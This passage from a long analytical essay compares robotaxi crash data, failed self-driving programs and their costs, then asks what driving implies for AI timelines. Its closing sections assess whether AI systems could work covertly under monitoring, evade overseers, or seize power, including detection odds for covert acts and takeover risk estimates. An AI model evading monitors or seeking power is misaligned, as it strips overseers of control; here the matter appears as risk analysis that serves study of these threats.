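Waymo's cars also drive only on streets the company has mapped, but this is less of an advantage because the benchmark comes from the same areas. The match isn't perfect. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, which suggests that its cars use slower streets. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If its cars drive more at night, when crashes are more common, the benchmark is unfair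 to Waymo. A larger limitation is that none of these cities has snowy winters, so the results may not apply to cities that do.

Many of the cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang found an injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, but in 44% of those with someone inside the car. If we raise Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, it is still about 72% below the benchmark. The airbag figures are also evidence of a real improvement, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

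Empty trips also add traffic. But at Waymo's current injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased.

Waymo's data can't be used to measure the harm its cars cause without being in a collision themselves. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. It leaves out a blocked ambulance, a child who has to jump back from a car passing a school bus, and a crash between two other vehicles swerving around a stopped robotaxi. Human crash statistics have the same gap, but a power failure can make many robotaxis stop at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

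### Tesla's shorter record

Motorhead counts 24 crashes by Tesla's driverless robotaxis in NHTSA's data through September 2026, over nearly 2 million miles. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's robotaxis had 19 earlier crashes with a safety monitor in the car.

Tesla's 24 crashes in 2 million miles come to 12 per million. For Waymo's driverless cars, the IIHS researchers counted 372 crashes over 50 million miles, or about 7.4 per million. They had first discarded about a quarter of the reports from all companies because the incidents happened off public roads, happened under manual control or were too trivial to be crashes. If a similar share of Tesla's reports were discarded, its rate would fall to about 9 per million, which is not clearly different from Waymo's given so few crashes. But NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage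 in June 2025, so Tesla's count probably leaves out some minor crashes that Waymo had to report, making Tesla look better in the comparison.

The injury data don't establish the further claim in Motorhead's headline, that the robotaxis are less safe than human drivers. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24, which put someone in hospital. Over 2 million miles in Austin, human drivers would have about three injury crashes at the IIHS rate and six or seven at Waymo's. One is fewer than either, but drivers who average three over that distance would still have one or none about a fifth of the time.

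A proper comparison would need Tesla's mileage by city and month, which the company doesn't publish. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo volunteers such figures, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for its rivals. NHTSA's records are also hard to compare because companies fill them in differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from another company. Towing is also a poor measure of how serious a crash was, because companies tow robotaxis that can't restart themselves even when the damage is slight.

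In its safety report, Tesla advertises about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have, but that figure is for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), not robotaxis. Motorhead objects that the report understates crashes and that its mix of roads is changing, with city miles up from 36% to 42% of the total in about a year.

Crash counts for the same system look alarming when they leave out the miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most in any month, and that four of them killed seven people in total. At the pace reported in May, owners would have driven about 900 million supervised miles in July, and the 236 crashes include some under Tesla's older Autopilot system. Lambert's complaint that Tesla withholds the description of each crash is better founded, because without it outsiders can't tell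 whether the software, the owner or another driver made the mistake.

### How a safe average can hide odd failures

Waymo's record on ordinary city streets contradicts the strongest version of the stall argument, which holds that self-driving cars will stop improving before they are as reliable as human drivers. The record also fits the view that Waymo took so long because it had to meet a high standard. It does not refute the claim that the software handles unfamiliar situations badly, because such situations cause few crashes.

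Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, 950 in ordinary situations and 50 in odd ones. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet avoids nine in ten of the ordinary crashes but has three times as many of the odd ones. Its total is 95 + 150 = 245, about 75% fewer than the human total. Yet odd situations now account for 61% of its crashes, up from 5%. Someone who follows the news would mostly see real failures that a person would have avoided, even though the statistics correctly show that the car is much safer overall.

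Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data, not on "a single viral video". That is sensible advice for comparing crash rates, but some of the failures that worry regulators haven't caused any crashes, so crash rates don't reflect them.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times in autumn 2026, about once per 2 million miles, without a collision. If one such entry in a thousand killed a road worker, that would add one fatal crash per 2 billion miles, about 2% of the human rate in the IIHS data. If one in fifty did, the added rate would be nearly half the human rate. Eleven entries are too few to show which estimate is closer. By the rule of three, they show only that the risk of a collision is probably below about 27% per entry.

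## Missed forecasts, money spent and programs closed

Waymo built its safety record years after the industry had expected driverless cars to be common. Between 2012 and 2019, many company leaders publicly predicted when these cars would arrive. When Ford invested in the self-driving company Argo AI in 2017, it expected to bring level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021, according to Just Auto.

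| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Delay by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | 3 years |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | self-driving technology ready for several models by 2020 | every Nissan on sale still needs a human driver | 6 years so far |
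| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | self-driving cars give most Lyft rides within five years | people still drive the great majority | 5 years so far |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | a Tesla crosses the United States without human help by the end of 2017 | first such drive in early 2026, by Koopman's account | 8 years |
| Ford, 2017 | level 4 cars broadly on the market by 2021 | Ford stopped funding the work in 2022 | abandoned |
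| GM, 2017 | robotaxis in a dense city in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | 2½ years |
| Waymo, 2018 | up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis by about 2022 | about 4,000 cars of all types in October 2026 | 4 years so far |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | about 1,000 in October 2026 | 6 years so far |

Google and GM each forecast a first service, and both missed by about three years. Forecasts of large fleets were much less accurate. Waymo now plans to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), about five years later than it once hoped.

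This pattern makes sense if a company can get cars to drive safely in one suburb long before they can drive almost everywhere. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, told an audience in Austin that the cars might be three years away in some places and thirty in others.

The table overstates experts' optimism, because people remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to level 5. Executives also had to attract investors and engineers, so some may have privately expected longer delays. The missed dates are good evidence that company leaders forecast their own products poorly, but the dates don't show which part of the work took longer than expected.

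### Four programs that closed

Several companies gave up before they had a driverless service, and one gave up after it had launched one.

| Program | Years | Approximate cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | 2015–2020 | $2 billion | cost and impatient investors, after a fatal crash |
| Argo AI | 2016–2022 | $3.6 billion committed | the owners' patience |
| Apple's car | 2014–2024 | more than $10 billion | unclear, though Apple kept changing the design |
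| Cruise's robotaxis | 2016–2024 (under GM) | more than $10 billion | an accident, then cost |

Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick once called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). A rival with no drivers to pay could have undercut it. TechCentral's *Uber has spent more than $1-billion on driverless cars* (2019) reports that Uber spent $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018 on self-driving and a few other projects, such as flying cars. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that by 2020 the unit was spending roughly $500 million a year, which is consistent with the $130 million loss that Uber (2020) reported for the last quarter of 2019. At that rate, the total since 2016 comes to about $2 billion.

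In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, and invested $400 million in the company. The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion and gave Uber 26% of it. On paper, Uber's stake was worth about $2.2 billion more than the cash it had put in, a gain that roughly matched what the unit had cost. But the deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Aurora's shares lost some 80% of their value in 2022.

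Uber's finance chief, Nelson Chai, said in a remark published with the company's results that selling units like its self-driving division had made Uber "much more focused" and that it was on track to meet its profitability goals in 2021. Investors had been pressing for a change of strategy for months, and the pandemic had halved ride bookings.

In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her, and that its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People cross outside crosswalks every day, so poor engineering explains the failure better than a shortage of data. Mathews (2024) writes in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*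 that Uber never regained trust after the crash. But Uber kept the program going for more than two and a half years afterwards, so cost and impatience were probably the more immediate reasons it sold the unit.

Argo AI closed without having had a comparable accident. Ford had committed $1 billion to it, and Volkswagen added $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit worth $1.6 billion, according to Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*. Ford wrote off about $500 million in cash, according to Courthouse News. The $2.7 billion that news reports of the closure often gave as Ford's loss was a reduction in Argo's value on Ford's books.

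Ford (2022) gave investors an unusually full explanation. Jim Farley, the chief executive, said the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion or more in level 4 driving without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale. John Lawler, the finance chief, expected that to take more than five years. He also said "we're not capital constrained", and the company had $32 billion in cash. Doug Field, the head of technology development, thought talented people were scarcer than money. Ford came closest of the four owners to blaming rare events when Farley included, in his list of missing breakthroughs, neural networks that could learn to drive in complex cities more safely than people do.

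Ford moved several hundred of Argo's engineers to a supposedly easier goal, level 3 driving, in which drivers may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. Ford expected to offer level 3 driving between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, the company was promising it for 2028.

Apple never publicly explained why it ended its car project in February 2024. The New York Times put the cost at more than $10 billion over a decade. According to press accounts, the design changed repeatedly, from a car without a steering wheel to one with ordinary driver assistance. Apple tested its software in California only with safety drivers, so outsiders can't tell how it would have performed without them.

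Cruise got much further, running driverless taxis in San Francisco. GM had bought it for $1 billion in 2016, when it had fewer than 50 employees. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, citing company filings, reports operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million. Mathews writes that GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, but Silicon UK puts GM's own investment at $2.4 billion.

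When GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxis, it cited the time and resources needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). She did not give the October 2023 accident as the reason. But Cruise had carried no paying passengers since then. It cost GM $1.3 billion in 2024 alone, while Waymo kept expanding. Without the accident, GM would have weighed the same costs against a growing business.

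### What Waymo has cost

Google spent about $1.1 billion on its self-driving project from 2009 to 2015, according to documents from its lawsuit against Uber. Waymo first took outside money in 2020, when it raised $3 billion, and it raised $2.5 billion more in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a further $16 billion in February 2026, in a round that valued the company at $126 billion. The four rounds add up to about $27 billion.

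Waymo's parent, Alphabet, was to supply $13 billion of the $16 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). The valuation was still far above the roughly $30 billion that analysts had estimated five years earlier (Fortune, 2026). At the start of December 2026, Waymo was in early talks about a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion (Eastmoney, *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元*, 2026).

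In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan. It reportedly pays 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). That margin alone costs more than $260 million a year, so the lenders evidently see a substantial risk.

Alphabet publishes Waymo's losses only as part of a division called Other Bets. Hong reports that the division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $372 million. It lost about as much in those three months as Uber's unit had spent in five years. Waymo is the division's largest business and probably accounts for most of the loss. Alphabet can afford the loss, which equals about 5% of the company's $40.6 billion operating profit that quarter.

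There is also little information about the cost of each car. In 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a car with all its equipment cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which suggests a figure above $100,000. Waymo has since moved to a cheaper set of sensors. If it adds 16,000 cars at $100,000 each, they will cost $1.6 billion, which is about a third of the new loan and less than the division loses in a quarter.

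A rough calculation suggests that Waymo may be far from making a profit. Its cars drive about 145 miles a day, and in California about half of those miles are empty. If passengers pay $3 a mile, each car brings in about $79,000 a year. Other Bets is losing money at a rate of $8.2 billion a year, and covering that loss would take about 100,000 more cars, even if they cost nothing to buy or run. Waymo could also become profitable by spending less on research and expansion. Lawler's 2022 estimate that profit at scale was more than five years away still looks reasonable, but if Ford thought the service itself was just as far off, it was wrong.

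### Too expensive, or abandoned too early

One could argue from these sums that data-hungry learning is a dead end for most companies. Waymo needed tens of billions of dollars to build a service in 15 cities, and companies as large as GM and Ford gave up. On this view, learning from huge amounts of data works, but few companies can afford it.

But collecting driving data was a small part of the cost. If a test car averages 25 miles an hour and carries two staff who each cost $50 an hour, each mile costs $4 in wages. At that rate, the roughly 1.3 million autonomous miles Google had driven by early 2016 would have cost about $5 million, or half of 1% of what it had spent. Even the 20 million road miles that Waymo drove before opening to the public would have cost only about $80 million. Labelling and computing add to this, but most of the money probably went on engineers and other staff. Uber's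 unit had about 1,200 employees, so its $500 million a year came to more than $400,000 per employee. Tesla gets its driving data from customers at almost no cost, yet it went driverless later than Waymo.

Not all the companies that quit had run out of money. Ford said it could afford to continue, and Apple was one of the richest companies in the world, so both are better described as unwilling to keep paying than unable. Argo, however, looked for other investors and found none, and Uber's unit would have used up its funds by the end of 2021.

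The other reading is that most of these companies stopped before they had properly tested the approach. Argo closed after six years, and Uber's unit had even less time. When Google's project was six years old, in 2015, it had just given Steve Mahan his ride through Austin and was still five years from opening a public service. If Google had closed it then, sceptics could have cited the closure as evidence that self-driving cars didn't work. The later companies could build on what others had learned, so they should have needed fewer years, but we can't tell how many fewer.

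This reading fits Argo and Uber well. It fits Cruise less well, because Cruise had more than $10 billion and logged about 5 million driverless miles. Cruise did test the approach, and the test exposed a dangerous fault that the company then handled dishonestly. Apple's project is hardly evidence for either reading, since Apple never settled on what it was trying to build.

The closures therefore provide little support for the argument that data-hungry learners stall on rare events. Companies would spend heavily, make slow progress and quit if that argument were true, but also if each extra nine of reliability took years of work, as Karpathy says. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether the abandoned systems' failure rates were still falling when the programs closed, and none of the owners published enough data to show that.

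### Learning from the winner

Studying Waymo alone cannot establish that its methods were the right ones, because the companies that failed may have done the same things. Drawing lessons from successes without checking the failures is called survivorship bias. If ten companies each have a 20% chance of success, purely by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and its managers will be able to describe a strategy that appears to explain the result.

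Uber, Argo and Cruise failed despite using many of the same methods as Waymo. Their cars all combined lidar, radar and cameras with detailed maps, and Cruise also had remote staff. These methods may have been necessary for an early robotaxi service, but they weren't enough. This weakens the argument that the engineering around the learner caused Waymo's success, at least when that success is the only evidence.

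Luck probably mattered too. Cruise's estimate of how often its fault would cause a serious crash implies a 5% to 39% chance of at least one in its 5 million driverless miles, so Cruise was somewhat unlucky to have one so early. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 7 million miles by then, and an equally dangerous fault would have had a 7% to 50% chance of causing a crash over that distance. Waymo may have had no such fault, or it may have found and fixed one before anybody was hurt.

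Waymo also started years earlier than most of the others and, unlike most of them, had an owner that tolerated losses for more than 15 years. That patience looks wise in hindsight because the cars eventually worked, but it would look like a refusal to admit failure if they hadn't.

Companies that are still trying offer a better test, because observers can record their predictions before the results are in. Wayve and Tesla are trying to build robotaxis with less equipment than Waymo and more reliance on learning. If either matches Waymo's injury rate over a hundred million driverless miles after spending far less, much of what Waymo spent was the cost of going first. If both fall short after as many years and as much money as Waymo had, the case for Waymo's more expensive methods will no longer rest on its success alone.

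## What driving suggests about other AI systems, including dangerous ones

People who doubt bold forecasts about AI often point to self-driving cars. LeCun did so in November 2026, when he answered Musk's claim about superintelligence. Spelled out, the argument from driving runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-driving developers had vast amounts of data, tens of billions of dollars and a clear goal.
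2. They still needed more than a decade to produce a service that works in chosen areas.
3. The main cause was that their software learns inefficiently from rare events, and other AI systems learn in much the same way.
4. Most other demanding tasks, including the most dangerous ones, come with less data and a vaguer goal.
5. So AI systems will be slow to master those tasks too.

If this is right, governments and companies have years to prepare for AI systems that could do great harm.

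Self-driving cars took more than a decade to develop, but developers had ample data and money only towards the end of that time. Google's project began with about a dozen engineers, and Waymo took 15 years to drive its first 100 million fully autonomous miles. The vision-language models that now help Waymo's cars interpret strange scenes didn't exist for most of that period. Developers therefore spent part of the decade waiting for better AI, and those in other fields won't have to wait for the same advances.

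The claim about the cause is only half right, because self-driving cars were delayed both by inefficient learning and by a very high safety bar. An equally inefficient learner could master a task with a low bar much sooner.

### Christiano's lost bets

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, has considered the comparison after losing a bet about self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail them in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made similar bets about a dozen times. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) conceded that he had lost. He had given ten cities a 60% chance after 10 to 20 hours of reading. In hindsight he thought 30–40% would have been right, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

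His experience doesn't match the common story that everyone in the field was wildly optimistic. The three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars said even 50% seemed crazy. Three people are a small sample, but company leaders' public forecasts are also a poor guide to what engineers believed.

A miss like this should move someone who is unsure about AI forecasts in general slightly towards scepticism. Suppose optimists gave ten cities by 2023 a 60% chance and sceptics gave it 10%. The miss was then 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 times as likely on the sceptics' view, so someone who began evenly split between the two views should now be 69% confident in the sceptics'. Christiano calls his shift towards scepticism "pretty small".

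His next forecast was more accurate. In a 2023 reply to a reader, he guessed that in about two and a half years the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo alone had passed that mark by mid-September 2026, at most about eight months later than he guessed. The original bet was wrong by about three years, which is a large error over seven years but not the kind one would expect if the technology had stalled.

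Christiano gives two reasons for not generalising from driving. People evolved to perceive the world and react to it quickly, so driving may be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, even though it feels easier to us. Driving also requires unusual vigilance, because most minutes are easy and the driver must avoid mistakes in the rare exciting ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and think about their code before anyone uses it. He does expect one lesson to apply throughout machine learning, which is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is bigger than it looks from outside.

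Karpathy gives driving more weight. He told Patel that many of his intuitions come from his five years at Tesla, and that the march of nines has lengthened his AI timelines. He grants that mistakes are tolerable in casual programming, but says one flaw in a real product's code could leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel pointed out that an AI agent writes code so fast that even one catastrophic mistake per seven years' worth of work would happen soon. A thousand copies of an agent would get through seven years of work in under three days.

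Patel also objected that much of the decade went on giving cars basic perception and some common sense, both of which large general models now supply. Putting AI to work in a new field might therefore resemble taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Waymo needed 54 months to get from its first tests to a public service in the Phoenix suburbs, but only 10 in Tampa. Karpathy was not sure he agreed, because today's models still have many gaps and he does not expect them to generalise automatically.

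### One success or no failures

Karpathy's comparison works for companies that have to answer for their mistakes. A bank can't use an agent that leaks customers' data once in a thousand jobs. A thief who uses the same agent may not care how many attempts fail, as long as one succeeds:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. A car that handled only 10% of its trips correctly would never be allowed on public roads.

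In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both standards on the same questions. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. They solved every group when one success among several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, they solved 85.8% of the groups on average.

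The gap was much larger for weaker models. Among 12 representative models, the share of groups solved with several tries ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the share solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A model can therefore be very poor at a job that demands consistency and still be nearly as good as the best models at a job that needs one success, provided someone can tell which attempt worked. The team kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so error rates are probably lower on easy questions in general.

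The figure of 99.5% is too pessimistic for many real attacks, because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an approach can't work at all, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The first attempt still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is now only about 50%. Defenders also respond. Even if attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, a 10% risk after each failure that someone notices and stops the attacks lowers the attacker's overall chance from 99.5% to about 53%.

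Some harmful projects also require many steps, all of which must go right. Sceptics are on firmer ground here, because an error rate that hardly matters for a single step becomes crippling over a long chain. Much depends on whether the person or system doing the work can notice a mistake and try the step again:

| Chance of success at each step | All 50 steps right, one try each | All 50 steps right, up to three tries each |
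|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.001% | 67% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% | more than 99.9% |

A driver usually can't undo a mistake. A collision is permanent, and a car that has entered a closed freeway lane is already among the road crew. Programmers can usually recover from their mistakes, because a failed test reveals the error and the old version of the code is still there. Long chains of steps are therefore an obstacle mainly when errors are hidden, damaging or permanent.

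### Time to think and cheap practice

A car also has to run its software on board, within a fraction of a second. One reader of Christiano's post worked out how much a bigger computer would reduce a Tesla's range. The chip used 36 watts, which would drain about two thirds of 1% of the battery over ten hours of driving. Ten times the computing would take about 6%, and a hundred times would take most of the battery. A model in a data centre has no such limit and can work on one problem for hours.

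This difference probably explains only part of the delay. Developers can train a large model and have a small one copy it, as Waymo does, and extra thinking time would help a car less than it helps a mathematician. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about visual perception, where more reasoning improved results far less than on text and symbols. Sceptics can fairly say that general AI systems are still weakest at the kind of task driving depends on.

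Quick, easy checking seems to matter more. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but finding out whether simulated practice had halved a car's mistakes around one rare hazard could take 116 million miles of driving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress has sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

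Mathematics is the most striking counterexample to the claim that data-hungry systems must be slow at everything difficult. Kelly and colleagues contrast mistakes such as miscounted mugs with AI-assisted progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. An AI system can discard any number of failed proofs before finding one that works, but proving a theorem is very different from driving on a busy street.

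Public acceptance is another difference. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, despite the cars' better safety record, as an example of people blocking a beneficial technology. Criminals don't wait for permits or public trust, so institutional delays hold back legitimate uses of AI more than harmful ones.

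### What general AI systems could do in late 2026

The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress with a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

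Succeeding half the time is a very low standard for a driver. If a model were equally likely to make a ruinous mistake in every hour of a task, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success would shrink to about 9 hours at 80%, 23 minutes at 99% and 2 minutes at 99.9%. Human drivers, at 25 miles an hour, average about 20,000 hours between reported crashes, so they have an even chance of driving about 14,000 hours without one. If METR's trend continued, the 50% horizon would grow from 27 hours to 14,000 in about 2.7 years. This calculation is not a forecast, because a long programming project is not much like a long drive. But the need for high reliability gives much less protection against a system that improves tenfold a year than against one that improves slowly.

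The measure has weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models were past 30 minutes by early 2025, so their gains since then have been in the harder range. A reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR has misjudged how long the tasks take people, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

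A bigger concern is whether the horizon describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters estimate from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That still implies a much shorter horizon than 27 hours. At METR's pace, horizons grow by a factor of 33 in about 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, so real work may lag by more than that.

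Open-ended tasks are harder still. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks whose results are not. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers unambiguously. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the argument from driving better than anything in programming or mathematics does, because Waymo's cars also lacked judgment in several of their odd failures.

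Even so, AI can speed up open-ended work without being able to do it alone. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on this estimate in forecasting that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. However, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

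Christiano's forecast has changed far more since 2023 than it did because of the lost bets. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Some other informed people remain more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 prediction, put the chance above 50%.

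### Which dangerous tasks are like driving

Dangerous tasks differ from one another in the same respects that separate driving from programming.

| Kind of task | Failures it allows | How soon mistakes become clear | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws in software | many | often at once | weak |
| Fraud or propaganda aimed at many people | many | fairly soon, from who responds | weak |
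| Making a physical weapon | few, because materials are costly and accidents can kill | slowly | strong |
| Working undetected inside a closely watched organisation | very few | perhaps only when someone acts on them | strong |
| Seizing control of a country | perhaps none | too late to correct | strong |

The slow development of self-driving cars doesn't imply a similar delay for AI-driven cyberattacks or fraud. Attackers can succeed by making many attempts, even if most fail, and unreliable software can already do that. The comparison is more reassuring for physical weapons. A model can learn from text how a process should go, but practical work brings problems that nobody has written down, and a failed trial may not show what went wrong.

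Secrecy also requires consistency. If overseers have a 1% chance of noticing each covert act, an AI system that commits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting caught. A system that can't answer easy questions the same way every time would struggle to keep up a deception for months, unless monitoring is so weak that a slip goes unnoticed.

Doing these tasks with a human partner is more like using driver assistance than running a robotaxi. Carmakers sold software that needed a watchful driver years before anyone could remove the driver. Similarly, a skilled person could catch a model's mistakes and supply the judgment it lacks, so AI may help people do serious harm well before it could do so alone. This help is least useful to people who lack the skill to notice the mistakes, much as a learner driver would struggle to supervise an unreliable car.

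An attempt by AI systems to take power would resemble driving more than most crimes do, because it would involve a long chain of actions that the systems could not fully rehearse, against people who would react to the first visible failure. Christiano still puts the risk of such a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He expects a superintelligent system to learn well from real-world experience, and thinks that even training entirely inside a data centre could produce one that people would have little chance of controlling.

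If he is right about how such a system would learn, the history of driving has little bearing on it, because self-driving software needed thousands of times as much practice as a person. A change in sample efficiency should be easiest to see in physical work. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
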